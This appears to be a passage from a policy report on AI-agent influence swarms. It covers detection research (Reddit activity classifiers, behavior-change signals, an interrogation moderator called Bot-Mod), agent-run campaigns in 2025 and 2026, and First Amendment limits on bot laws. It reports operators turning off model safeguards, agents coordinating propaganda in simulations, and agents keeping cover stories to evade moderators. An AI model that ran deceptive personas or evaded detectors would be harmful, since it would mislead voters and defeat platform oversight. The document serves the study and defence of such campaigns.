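Platforms have caught many coordinated networks because their accounts were too alike, for example because they posted the same sentences, reshared the same obscure posts or registered within hours of one another. A worker who runs 100 accounts has little time to make each one distinct, but AI agents remove that limit. Rules against hidden coordination will keep working only if agents leave other signs of it. So far they usually have, but most of the evidence comes from crude campaigns or from tests that were easier than real enforcement.

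### What distinguishes a swarm

In their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm by five properties. Its agents have persistent identities and memories. They pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's responses. They need little human oversight, and they can work across platforms. An older botnet that repeats one slogan on a fixed schedule has almost none of these properties.

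In the Measure 4 campaign, a swarm might include a nurse, a retired teacher and a shop owner, each with months of posts about other things. If readers ignored the nurse's claim about the hospital but argued with the teacher about taxes, the others could start talking about taxes too. Schroeder and colleagues expect realistic portraits, local slang and irregular posting times to get past detectors that look for synchronized activity. The table lists each property with an older sign that it weakens and one that may survive.

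| Property | Older sign it weakens | Sign that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identities and memory | Empty profiles, characters who contradict themselves | Accounts bought from one seller or opened in one burst |
| Shared goals, varied wording | Identical text and slogans | Many accounts promoting the same claim, post or website |
| Adaptation in real time | Fixed schedules, synchronized posting | Many accounts changing course together |
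| Little human oversight | Posting hours that match a distant office | Shared devices, servers or payment records |
| Work on several platforms | Unusual volume on one platform | The same personas and websites elsewhere, if companies compare records |

The shared goal is the hardest sign to remove, because agents can't make a claim look popular unless many of them support it. But the hospital workers from the union meeting share a goal too, and they differ from the agents mostly in where their accounts came from. The workers opened theirs in different years and use their own phones, while the operator probably bought accounts in bulk and runs them from a few servers. Only the platform can see devices and logins, so detection will depend more on platforms as posts become less alike.

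Schroeder and colleagues don't expect any detector to stop every swarm. They want detection to make attacks more complicated, more expensive and more likely to be discovered. They also suggest optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let each user hide them. A real person labeled by mistake would then lose some readers instead of an account, though swarms could try to corrupt the shields with false reports.

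### Agent-run campaigns in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the documents, GoLaxy's system collected social media posts, built profiles of individuals and used an AI model to write messages tailored to them. The company had gathered material on 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents described work on Hong Kong and Taiwan but did not show a campaign against Americans, and GoLaxy denied running a bot network. Companies may exaggerate in such documents, so the documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build than of how well its system worked.

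A year later, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in The New York Times (*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, 2026) that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. Unnamed US officials said it was one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally prevent this. Frenkel and colleagues called the campaigns crude. The Iranian network posed as Americans, according to Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026) ("The New Bot Army").

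One of the Israeli firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to *NYT*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, IntelEye ran about 1,000 fake accounts that discussed Israel's coming election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said that the company "does not operate influence campaigns" and had been doing defensive research into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models. He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to raise engagement, and Sellek said they were not very successful.

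The 9,000 failures may mean that platforms blocked most of the accounts or that the seller delivered bad ones. Either way, they probably did not make the operation unaffordable. If each account had cost ten cents, the average price of verifying an account on X, the failures would have raised the cost of a working account to only $1.

Sellek denies the alleged purpose of the accounts, but not their existence. Enforcing a rule that required proof of intent to influence an election would mean settling that dispute. The mix of opinions for and against Netanyahu would not settle it, because it is consistent with both a test and an attempt to inflame both sides. A rule against secretly running 1,000 accounts applies in either case. Platforms that want to permit such research can require researchers to ask first, which the Zurich team on r/changemyview did not do.

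### What AI companies can see

AI companies can see a stage of an influence campaign that social networks can't, because operators write their plans and drafts in the company's product. According to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described Iranian state propagandists using Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Claude to produce articles. Neither activity necessarily leaves a suspicious pattern on a social network, and an editor who published such articles under a real name would not break a rule against false identities.

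In August 2026 OpenAI said it had blocked accounts behind a pro-Russian operation that used ChatGPT. Ginzburg (2026), in *OpenAI חשפה* ("OpenAI Revealed"), reported that the operation centered on a fictitious research institute that posed as Israeli. Its website published copied articles and claimed connections to scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. This may be the "International Burke Institute" that Meta removed after a lead from OpenAI. If so, the first clue came from the company that supplied the text rather than from the behavior of the institute's Facebook accounts.

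That source of clues disappears when operators download a model and run it themselves, as in the campaigns Frenkel and colleagues described. Nobody else sees the instructions, and no AI company can suspend the user. Researchers have shown that small models on ordinary computers can write short political messages in the voice of an assigned character, though this does not establish what a whole campaign would cost. The social networks' own detection is much more important against operators who run their own models.

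### Meta's assessment

Meta concluded in August 2026 that behavior-based detection still works. It had identified the networks in its report through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis, and it considers such traces hard to hide completely, even with AI. All of those networks used some generative AI that Meta could identify, whereas a year earlier Meta had seen AI-generated content as an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators.

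The uses of AI ranged from profile pictures to automated production of text, images and video. One Russian network gave its characters matching AI-generated portraits and videos, along with biographies and research articles. A network run from Israel connected an AI company's programming interface to clusters of fake accounts, which wrote comments relevant to each post to promote the network's main pages. Its operators called the tactic "Mother-Child". Meta believes the operators worked for several clients but did not name a company. The network targeted municipal elections in France and politics in Togo and Gabon, and a few of its bots targeted the New York mayoral race.

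The Israeli case supports Meta's conclusion. A search for identical text would miss comments written to fit each post, but the small accounts still had to comment on the main ones, and that relationship was visible. Meta also wrote that it had not yet seen agents "deployed extensively at scale" by the people it tracks, and that defenders would probably not keep their advantage indefinitely. A month later, The New York Times described agent-run accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Both reports can be true if the campaigns were small, as "hundreds" of agents suggests.

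But Meta can count only the networks it found. Suppose operators run 40 careless networks and 10 careful ones, and Meta's methods catch 90% of the careless networks and 10% of the careful ones. Meta finds 37 networks, all through their behavior, and misses 13. If the number of careful networks grows to 100 the next year, Meta finds 46, again all through their behavior, and misses 94, but its report would sound just as reassuring.

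Networks that outsiders find or create are a better test. Facebook and Instagram left most of the fake accounts from NATO's 2025 purchases online, although cheap accounts made for sale should have been easier to catch than a careful swarm. Whenever outsiders expose a network, Meta could add to this evidence by stating whether its systems had already flagged the accounts.

### How autonomous the campaigns are

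*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on the risks in Africa, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. The paper distinguishes coordination from autonomy, so a thousand accounts that repost centrally written messages on a schedule are coordinated but are not a swarm, even if AI wrote all the text. The table applies the paper's four levels of automation to cases from 2026.

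| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages for people | The former Sputnik Moldova editor's articles |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | Supplies distinct characters, which people direct | The Burke Institute's invented analysts |
| Adaptive multi-agent campaign | Changes messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision | Possibly the campaigns in The New York Times |
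| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes intermediate goals and reassigns tasks | None publicly known |

The third row is uncertain because an agent can open accounts and post without supervision, as US officials described, and still ignore how readers respond. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations to come before fully autonomous ones. In mixed operations, AI produces many versions of a message, while people supply local knowledge, judgment and accounts that others already trust.

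Mixed operations could be harder to catch than swarms. If activists or influencers post AI-written messages from their own accounts, much like the 400 supporters who lent theirs to a campaign's agent, the platform finds real people with old accounts and separate phones. A payment record or a participant who talks to a reporter is more likely than posting patterns to reveal that one operator supplies the messages.

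A shortage of data makes AI models perform worse in many African languages than in English, so an agent writing in one of them may make mistakes that a native speaker notices, much as the strange Hindi names exposed the stockpile of accounts in Pakistan. But the same shortage weakens automated moderation, which may miss coded local expressions or flag innocent ones. An operator can also hire a local speaker or switch to a widely spoken language such as French. Countries with less-studied languages may therefore face both less capable agents and less capable detectors, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

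### Simulated operators

Outsiders can rarely watch a campaign as it happens, and *IO Factory* (2026) notes that some important signals may become clear only afterward. Some researchers therefore build artificial social networks and release agents into them.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) describes a simulation of 50 agents on a network resembling X. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with preferences drawn from real Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned toward the campaign's message and half against it. In each of 50 rounds, every agent saw recommended posts and chose whether to post, comment, reshare or follow someone. The researchers ran each of three conditions three times.

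- In the first, the operators knew only their goal.
- In the second, they also knew which accounts were their teammates.
- In the third, they met privately every five rounds to review their results. Each proposed three ideas, and a separate agent combined the ideas into a ranked list of five strategies.

Coordination increased with each step. The operators followed and replied to one another more, their posts became more alike, they reshared more of the same material, and the hashtag spread sooner. Knowing their teammates was almost as effective as holding strategy meetings. One agent explained that it wanted to reshare a post because several teammates had already engaged with it. Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the researchers later found consistent results with 500 agents.

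"Without human direction" is accurate only for the agents' individual actions, since people set the goal and, in two conditions, named the team. The result is still worrying because the agents did work that a troll farm's managers once did. A person who can list ten accounts and describe a goal no longer needs to schedule who reshares what.

Orlando and colleagues' simulation is fairly encouraging for detection. They measured how much the operators' reshares overlapped, using nearly the same similarity formula that Pacheco and colleagues use to find coordinated accounts, and the better organized the operators were, the more alike they became. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing, also from simulations, that agents' resemblance to people, persistence, sensitivity to context and configurability make their manipulation "fundamentally difficult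 to detect". But Orlando and colleagues' agents produced the clusters that detectors look for, even though they wrote varied posts and acted on their own.

The operators in the study had no reason to avoid looking coordinated, because nothing in the reported design punished them for it. Real platforms suspend accounts, and real operators learn from the suspensions. One account in five in the study was an operator, whereas on a real network it might be one in several thousand, and the suspicious cluster would sit among clusters of fans, colleagues and activists. The ordinary users were AI agents too, so the study cannot show whether the campaign would have persuaded people. The safest conclusion is that today's agents coordinate visibly by default, but the study doesn't show that they always will.

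### Activity patterns on Reddit

A second approach is to examine one account at a time. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether an account's habits reveal a troll better than its words do. They used more than 38 million recorded steps from 12,064 Reddit users between 2015 and 2018. Reddit had identified 944 accounts as linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, but most had no visible activity, and the researchers kept only the 99 with at least ten interactions.

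They treated each user's history as a series of choices. After someone replied to a user's comment, for example, the user might answer, start a new thread or wait. A user's "policy" is the probability of taking each action in each situation. The simplest way to estimate it is to count past choices, and the researchers also trained models to imitate each user. They then trained one classifier on the policies and, for comparison, another on the text of the users' posts.

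The trolls posted again within a minute 25.2 percent of the time, compared with 12.8 percent for ordinary users, but they were also more likely to go silent for over three days. Half of the accounts mainly started new threads, and another 31 mainly commented directly on other people's threads. The trolls rarely replied within a conversation.

The researchers scored each classifier with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged accounts that really are trolls) with recall R (the share of trolls that it flags):

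F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

With full account histories, detection based on activity scored 94.9 percent and detection based on text scored 91.2 percent. With only an account's first three actions, the scores were 91.4 percent for activity and 74.2 percent for text. Each score is the average of separate scores for trolls and ordinary users. Trolls often began by opening several threads in quick succession, while new users usually replied to someone else's thread. Early detection is valuable because most people who see a post see it within hours.

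These scores make the classifiers seem more accurate than users would find them. Among 99 trolls and 11,965 other users, a classifier that caught 89 trolls and wrongly flagged ten other users would score 94.9 percent. On a platform with 1,000,000 accounts and only 100 trolls, the same error rates would catch 90 trolls and wrongly flag about 840 other users. Schneider and colleagues sensibly recommend combining activity with text and sending uncertain cases to human analysts instead of suspending accounts automatically.

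The data also come from human operators, and today's agents may behave quite differently. The Internet Research Agency's workers broadcast messages and seldom stayed to talk, perhaps because conversation takes time, which is hardly a constraint for an agent. The classifiers consistently missed three accounts that Reddit had identified as trolls but that mostly replied to people. Those accounts may have been genuine users that Reddit misidentified, or trolls that it identified from login data. An agent that argues patiently with voters would look more like those three than like the other 96.

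The researchers also simulated accounts that a troll takes over from a genuine user. When the genuine user had supplied a tenth of the history, detection based on activity scored 90.1 percent, against 88.1 percent for text. When the genuine user had supplied half, activity lost its advantage, scoring 86.1 percent against 86.6 percent. This matters if operators buy old accounts with real histories, because the agent's activity is then mixed with the previous owner's.

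### Changes in an account's behavior

An account that changes hands may be detectable by a change in its habits. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) wrote each Twitter account's history as one string of symbols for posts, replies, reshares and pauses, and another for content types such as links and hashtags. They divided the strings into sections and measured how much each section differed from earlier ones.

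A simplified version uses the similarity formula for coordinated accounts, but compares an account with its own past. Suppose a person makes two posts, one reply and one reshare in the first session, then one post, two replies and one reshare in the next. These counts form the lists (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). Their similarity is 5 ÷ 6, and their distance is 1 minus the similarity, or about 0.17. A bot that makes four reshares in every session has a distance of 0, and an account that switches from four replies to four posts has a distance of 1. Human accounts mostly fell between 0.1 and 0.3, while many automated accounts changed either very little or a great deal.

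The researchers compared their method with three older ones on 32 influence campaigns and on a botnet of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write its posts. Each test included about as many genuine accounts as false ones. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | 32 influence campaigns | ChatGPT botnet |
|---|---|---|
| Change in behavior | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Synchronized activity | 0.76 | 0.99 |
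| Shared hashtags | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Shared reposts | 0.53 | 0.99 |

Two of the older methods detected the botnet almost perfectly, even though its text was written by AI, because its accounts reposted the same material and were active at noticeably different hours from people. Its operator had automated the writing and little else. The older methods did much worse on the influence campaigns, which used a wider range of tactics.

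The 0.88 score overstates how well the method would find a new campaign. To classify each account, the researchers compared it with all the others in the same data set, including known members of the same campaign. The score therefore measures how well the method can help investigators find the rest of a network after they have identified most of it. Accounts in the same campaign changed in similar ways, but those patterns differed between campaigns, so a detector trained on one Russian operation may not work on the next. On the separate task of telling bots from people, the method scored 0.86 and Botometer scored 0.92.

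All of these accounts predate Twitter's 2023 renaming to X. An agent with a memory and a stable character could change over time in a more ordinary way than a script does, but these data don't show how often that would happen. The method should be more useful against an old account that suddenly gets a new operator, because the account's behavior changes abruptly at that point even if it looks human both before and after.

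### Questioning an agent

Platforms can also ask agents questions, which would be impractical with millions of people. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, built a system called Bot-Mod for networks like Moltbook, where the users are supposed to be agents. It looks for agents that have hidden goals but write posts that seem harmless.

1. A language model acting as moderator reads a post and estimates the probability of five intents: honest participation, disguised promotion, disguised political persuasion, extracting information, and spam.
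2. It asks the agent a question. One kind asks unexpectedly how the agent decided what to post, another asks for details that the moderator can check, and a third states confidently that the agent has a hidden goal and invites it to object.
3. The moderator calculates how probable the agent's exact answer would be if the agent had each of the five intents.
4. It updates the probabilities and asks another question, up to three in total, unless it is already at least 98 percent sure whether the agent is honest.
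5. It flags the agent if the four dishonest intents together have a probability of at least one half.

The update in the fourth step multiplies the old probability of each intent t by a factor that depends on the answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of t ∝ old probability of t × e^(β × (ℓ − μ)).

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of each token (a word or part of one) in the answer under intent t, μ is the usual value for answers to that kind of question, and β is a weight of 15.4 that the researchers fitted to training data. Suppose the moderator considers only two intents, and initially gives honest participation a probability of 70 percent and disguised promotion 30 percent. If ℓ − μ is 0.045 higher for promotion than for honest participation, the answer doubles the odds of promotion, because e^(15.4 × 0.045) is about 2. One such answer raises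 the probability of promotion to 46 percent, two raise it to 63 percent and three to 77 percent, so the moderator can flag the agent even though it never admitted anything.

Bot-Mod had a combined score of 0.736 for spotting dishonest agents and naming their intent, and 0.684 in communities it had not trained on. These scores were 22 and 14 percent higher than the best rival's. In communities it had trained on, it caught about 67 percent of dishonest agents and wrongly flagged 9 percent of honest ones. If 5 percent of 10,000 agents were dishonest, it would catch about 335 of them and wrongly flag about 865 honest agents. That may be good enough to choose which agents a person should review, but not to ban them.

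The researchers also told dishonest agents to behave innocently if a moderator questioned them. Bot-Mod's catch rate rose slightly, from 67.2 to 70.6 percent, apparently because agents that suddenly act innocent do not sound like ordinary participants. The catch rate of an AI judge that only read the same kind of conversation fell from 63.9 to 52.6 percent.

However, the researchers generated the agents' instructions and posts themselves, using real Moltbook posts as context. The agents ran on three small models with seven or eight billion parameters. The best models of 2026 are far stronger and could probably keep up a cover story more consistently, though a stronger moderator might offset some of that advantage. Bot-Mod also has to fit every agent into one of its five categories, and it does not address honest agents that cause harm by accident.

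The method would be harder to use on Facebook or X, where a person may ignore a moderator's questions for good reasons. It would suit accounts already labeled as agents, and a platform could make answering a condition of the label. But Bot-Mod counts an agent as dishonest if it pushes a political agenda while sounding even-handed. If a platform applied that category to agents discussing Measure 4, its moderators would have to decide which arguments were secretly partisan, a judgment that conduct rules are supposed to avoid.

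## Free-expression objections and the replies to them

Laws on bots either restrict what people publish or require them to add a notice to it. In the United States, opponents can challenge such laws on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. No court appears to have ruled on whether California's BOT Act is constitutional, so both sides argue from cases about billboards, leaflets, lawyers' advertisements and, more recently, chatbots and deepfakes.

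### Whose speech it is

If an agent's posts are not speech, a legislature can regulate them much as it regulates consumer products. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, found rough agreement among scholars that the First Amendment covers them. The Supreme Court has extended protection to new media such as video games, and an author can speak through a program even without being able to predict each message. For example, an operator who tells 1,000 agents to argue against a ballot measure has an obvious message, even if the agents choose the words.

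The operator's free-expression claim is weaker when the agent also chooses the message. The owner of TomWikiAssist, the agent that picked its own subjects for Wikipedia articles, would struggle to say which of their own opinions the editors had suppressed. According to *I Smell a Bot*, a Houston Law Review comment on the BOT Act, an operator who claims a bot's speech must also admit some control over the bot, which may help prove the intent to deceive that the act requires.

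Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) for the view that listeners have rights of their own. In that case the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask for "communist political propaganda" from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The foreign governments that sent the mail had doubtful rights, but the people who wanted to read it could sue to protect their own. Americans may likewise read what a Kremlin bot farm posts, so a ban on its opinions would be hard to defend. Requiring a label would be easier to defend, because readers lose nothing by learning that "Sue Williamson" is software run from Russia. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987) the Court upheld a law that classed some foreign films as "political propaganda", reasoning that it added information without stopping anyone from showing them.

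A third answer is that nobody is speaking. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had exchanged intimate messages with it, killed himself. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. It quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech," not speakers, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, replied that a language model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent.

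In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. But according to Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they were. She made no final ruling on this, and the parties settled in January 2026 before an appeals court could review it. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that courts have not yet given definitive guidance. OpenAI faces a similar dispute in a suit by a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

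EFF has the best reply to the "nobody" theory, which is that without protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. The risk is greater for political agents than for companion chatbots, because people use political agents to criticize officials. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, adds that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set guardrails. Courts seem likely to protect agents' political posts on one of these grounds.

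Free-speech protection for an agent's words need not extend to everything it does. Writing for FIRE, a free speech group, Tone (2026) opposes most liability for chatbots' answers in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, but accepts that speech may not be at issue when an agent breaks into someone else's computer system. Rules on how agents buy tickets or log in to shops should therefore face fewer constitutional objections than rules on how they post.

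### Whether a bot rule is content-neutral

Courts review a law more strictly if it applies based on a message's content. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a content-based law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, a content-neutral law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

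In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town let political signs be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to church services. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny because the limits on a sign depended on its message, and held that the town's harmless motives made no difference. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the city allowed digital signs only on the premises of the business they advertised. An official had to read a sign to apply the rule, but only to learn where the business was. The Court held that the rule was content-neutral because it treated all subjects alike.

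In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it barred from the United States. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but treated the law as content-neutral because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, whatever they posted. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which the law passed.

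The BOT Act covers only hidden bots that seek a sale or a vote, so an official would have to read a bot's messages to learn their purpose. In *Reed*, the Court said that a ban on using sound trucks for political speech would be content-based even if it treated every opinion alike, and the act's election provision looks similar. California could answer that *City of Austin* allows some rules that depend on a message's purpose, such as rules on soliciting money, but a court would probably still apply strict scrutiny.

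*I Smell a Bot* predicts that the act would survive. It argues partly that legislators had a neutral aim, which helps little after *Reed*. A better argument is that the bot notice resembles the sponsor's name on a campaign advertisement, a requirement that the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). The bot notice reveals less, since the operator can stay anonymous. The sales trigger is safer still, because deceptive commercial speech has little protection.

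The comment also suggests dropping the election trigger and counting web traffic as a commercial transaction, so that the law would cover people who use political bots to earn advertising money. That would remove the most vulnerable part of the act, but the law would then miss governments and campaigns that run bots without seeking advertising money.

A law covering every bot could avoid being content-based, but Lamo and Calo argue that no single public interest could justify labels on commercial bots, political bots and bots that write poetry. Limiting the law to sales and elections avoids that objection but makes the law content-based. They recommend accepting this and justifying each narrow law separately, starting with commerce. They also doubt that labels serve the purpose legislators had in mind after 2016, since labeled bots can still pad a politician's following or flood a hashtag.

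A coordination rule addresses that harm without mentioning a subject. Suppose a state forbade anyone to secretly run more than ten accounts on one platform that appear to belong to different people. The law would apply whether the accounts discussed Measure 4 or trophy hunting. Investigators might compare posts to prove that one operator ran the accounts, but they would read them much as Austin's officials read signs.

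Such a law would still have two weak points. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honors, and most of the justices agreed that a lie does not lose protection merely because it is false. An agent's claim to be a local nurse is also a lie, so the state should punish the secret control of many accounts, not the claim. The state would also have to show that the deception does real harm. In the TikTok case, the government also argued that China could covertly manipulate what Americans saw, but the Court relied on data collection. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to approve of this, because covert manipulation can be hard to tell from editorial discretion. Opponents would also cite the study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign by Eady and colleagues, which found no such harm.

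A pure volume limit, such as 20 posts a day per operator, is also content-neutral. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Court let New York control the loudness of concerts in Central Park through the city's sound system. But the interest behind the limit matters. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court struck down limits on campaign spending and called restricting some speakers to raise the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". A state that capped posts to keep agents from drowning out residents would come close to making the argument *Buckley* rejected. It would do better to argue that floods of posts make a service unusable, but even then a cap that silenced a news agency would burden too much speech.

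The government has more freedom to regulate speech in forums it runs. Lamo and Calo mention the thousands of identical comments, many probably from bots, that the Federal Communications Commission received about its internet rules. A county could almost certainly limit how many comments each person may leave on its page about Measure 4.

| Law | Content-neutral? | Likely review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
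| BOT Act, sales trigger | No | Lenient, as a rule on deceptive commerce | Some messages mix sales and opinion |
| BOT Act, election trigger | Probably not | Strict | Labeled bots can still fake popularity |
| Label for every bot | Yes | At least intermediate | Covers art, parody and research |
| Ban on secretly running many accounts | Probably | Intermediate | Thin evidence of harm to voters |
| Cap on posts | Yes | Intermediate | Restricts honest people who post a lot |

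### Compelled speech

Disclosure mandates also make people say things they would rather leave out. The government has the most freedom to do this in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A notice that a seller's agent is software fits that description well.

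In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court found that California went too far in requiring disclosures from pregnancy centers. Licensed centers had to post a notice about free or low-cost services from the state, including abortion. The Court found that the notice was not about the centers' own services and that abortion was a controversial topic. Unlicensed centers had to state that they were unlicensed. This was true, but the Court rejected that rule too, because California had not shown that the notice was needed and a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry 29 more words in up to 13 languages. The label "automated account" is short enough to fit beside any post, but a required paragraph on the dangers of AI would invite the same objection as the billboard notice.

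Outside commercial speech, even a requirement to disclose facts can face strict scrutiny. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money reached charities. But the Court said in a footnote that a state could require fundraisers to disclose their professional status. A bot label is similar, since both disclosures tell the listener who is asking and leave the rest of the message unchanged. The footnote is probably the best authority for requiring bot labels in politics, though it concerned people asking for money.

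In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation, foreign political interference and other categories. The judges held that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions on contested political questions. A rule requiring labels on bots does not require such opinions, but a law requiring platforms to report on influence operations might well do so, because a company must decide what counts as foreign interference before it can count cases.

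Results in more recent cases have been mixed. A federal judge refused to block a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has appealed to the Ninth Circuit (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). A new suit challenges a California law requiring mental health warnings on social media (Bilyk 2026, *'No 1st Amend exception for CA'*). These warnings are harder to defend as uncontroversial because they concern a disputed question of public health.

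A person who reviews and rewrites every draft from an AI model could object that a required "automated account" label is false, and a state has no good reason to make people say false things. Labeling particular messages avoids this problem better than labeling a whole account.

### Anonymity and proof of humanity

In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. She signed some only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned the fine, holding that authors may choose anonymity out of fear of retaliation or simply to protect their privacy. A law that made opponents of Measure 4 put their names on every post would have the same defect.

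Lamo and Calo argue that enforcing a bot-labeling rule can expose anonymous speakers, even though the label itself need not name anyone. They imagine a Twitter account that keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician, who complains to a prosecutor that it is an unlabeled bot. The prosecutor needs the operator's name to bring charges if the account is a bot, and the author has to come forward to prove it if it isn't, so the politician may learn who the critic is in either case. Lamo and Calo noted that no bill at the time gave an accused person a way to prove they were human without giving up their identity. The BOT Act still doesn't provide one, and as AI improves, a person can no longer prove they are human by holding a good conversation.

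The objection is serious because detectors wrongly flag many real people. The rules some courts apply when someone sues an anonymous critic for defamation offer a partial remedy. Lamo and Calo describe a widely used New Jersey standard, which a legislature could adapt to bots.

1. The state notifies the account through the platform and gives its owner time to object anonymously.
2. It identifies the particular posts that it believes software wrote.
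3. It presents evidence for every element of the offense, which should include more than a detector's score.
4. A judge weighs the need for the name against the harm of revealing it.

Personhood credentials, which were not available in 2019, offer a second remedy, although they can't show who wrote the posts. Lamo and Calo point out that a prosecutor doesn't have to accept a private company's word that an account is human, so the law would have to make such proof sufficient. Legislators could accept that some owners will let agents use their accounts, because the alternative is to identify innocent critics.

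Courts have recently become more willing to allow identity checks. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites. A year later the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media, according to Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt and oppose both rulings. Both laws are meant to protect children, so the rulings don't settle whether a state may require an adult who criticizes a politician to prove they are human.

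Jamie Lee Williams raised concerns about other effects on real people in *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* (2019), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Many platforms ban bots, so an account required to carry a bot label may be removed. She compared mandatory reporting systems for bots with US copyright law, which a president of Ecuador has used to censor critics. She also feared that platforms would make the owners of suspected bot accounts verify their identities, which would endanger transgender people, victims of domestic violence and others who avoid using their legal names online.

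These objections are strongest against duties on platforms. Williams thought the final BOT Act, which has no such duties, might be a good template for other states, even though it would leave some bots unlabeled. That tradeoff is reasonable because it avoids wrongful removals, but it helps explain why enforcement has been so hard to find.

### Hidden automation in journalism and research

Some automation works only if it goes undetected. A reporter testing whether a store charges people in poor neighborhoods more could send automated visits that appear to come from different places. If each visit identified the newspaper and the purpose of the test, the store could show everyone the same price. *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026) lists others with similar reasons not to identify themselves, including security researchers, archives and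 lawyers gathering evidence.

Publishers reply that when their sites receive millions of disguised requests, they can't tell a scholar from a company reselling their pages. H.R. 9915 partly accommodates both sides, because 200 visits from a reporter's script would rarely burden a site enough to violate the bill's first ban. But the bill's ban on disguises applies whether or not the visits burden the site, so a reporter who used an AI agent for the same 200 visits could break the law even if the site's owner noticed nothing.

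Hidden bots have also been useful in research on people. Lamo and Calo describe an experiment in which the political scientist Kevin Munger made Twitter bots that posed as Black or white men and reproached users who had harassed others using a racist slur. The reproaches worked best when they came from apparently white men with many followers. A bot label would have ruined the experiment, which depended on subjects believing that a person of a particular race was reproaching them. The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview also depended on hiding the bots.

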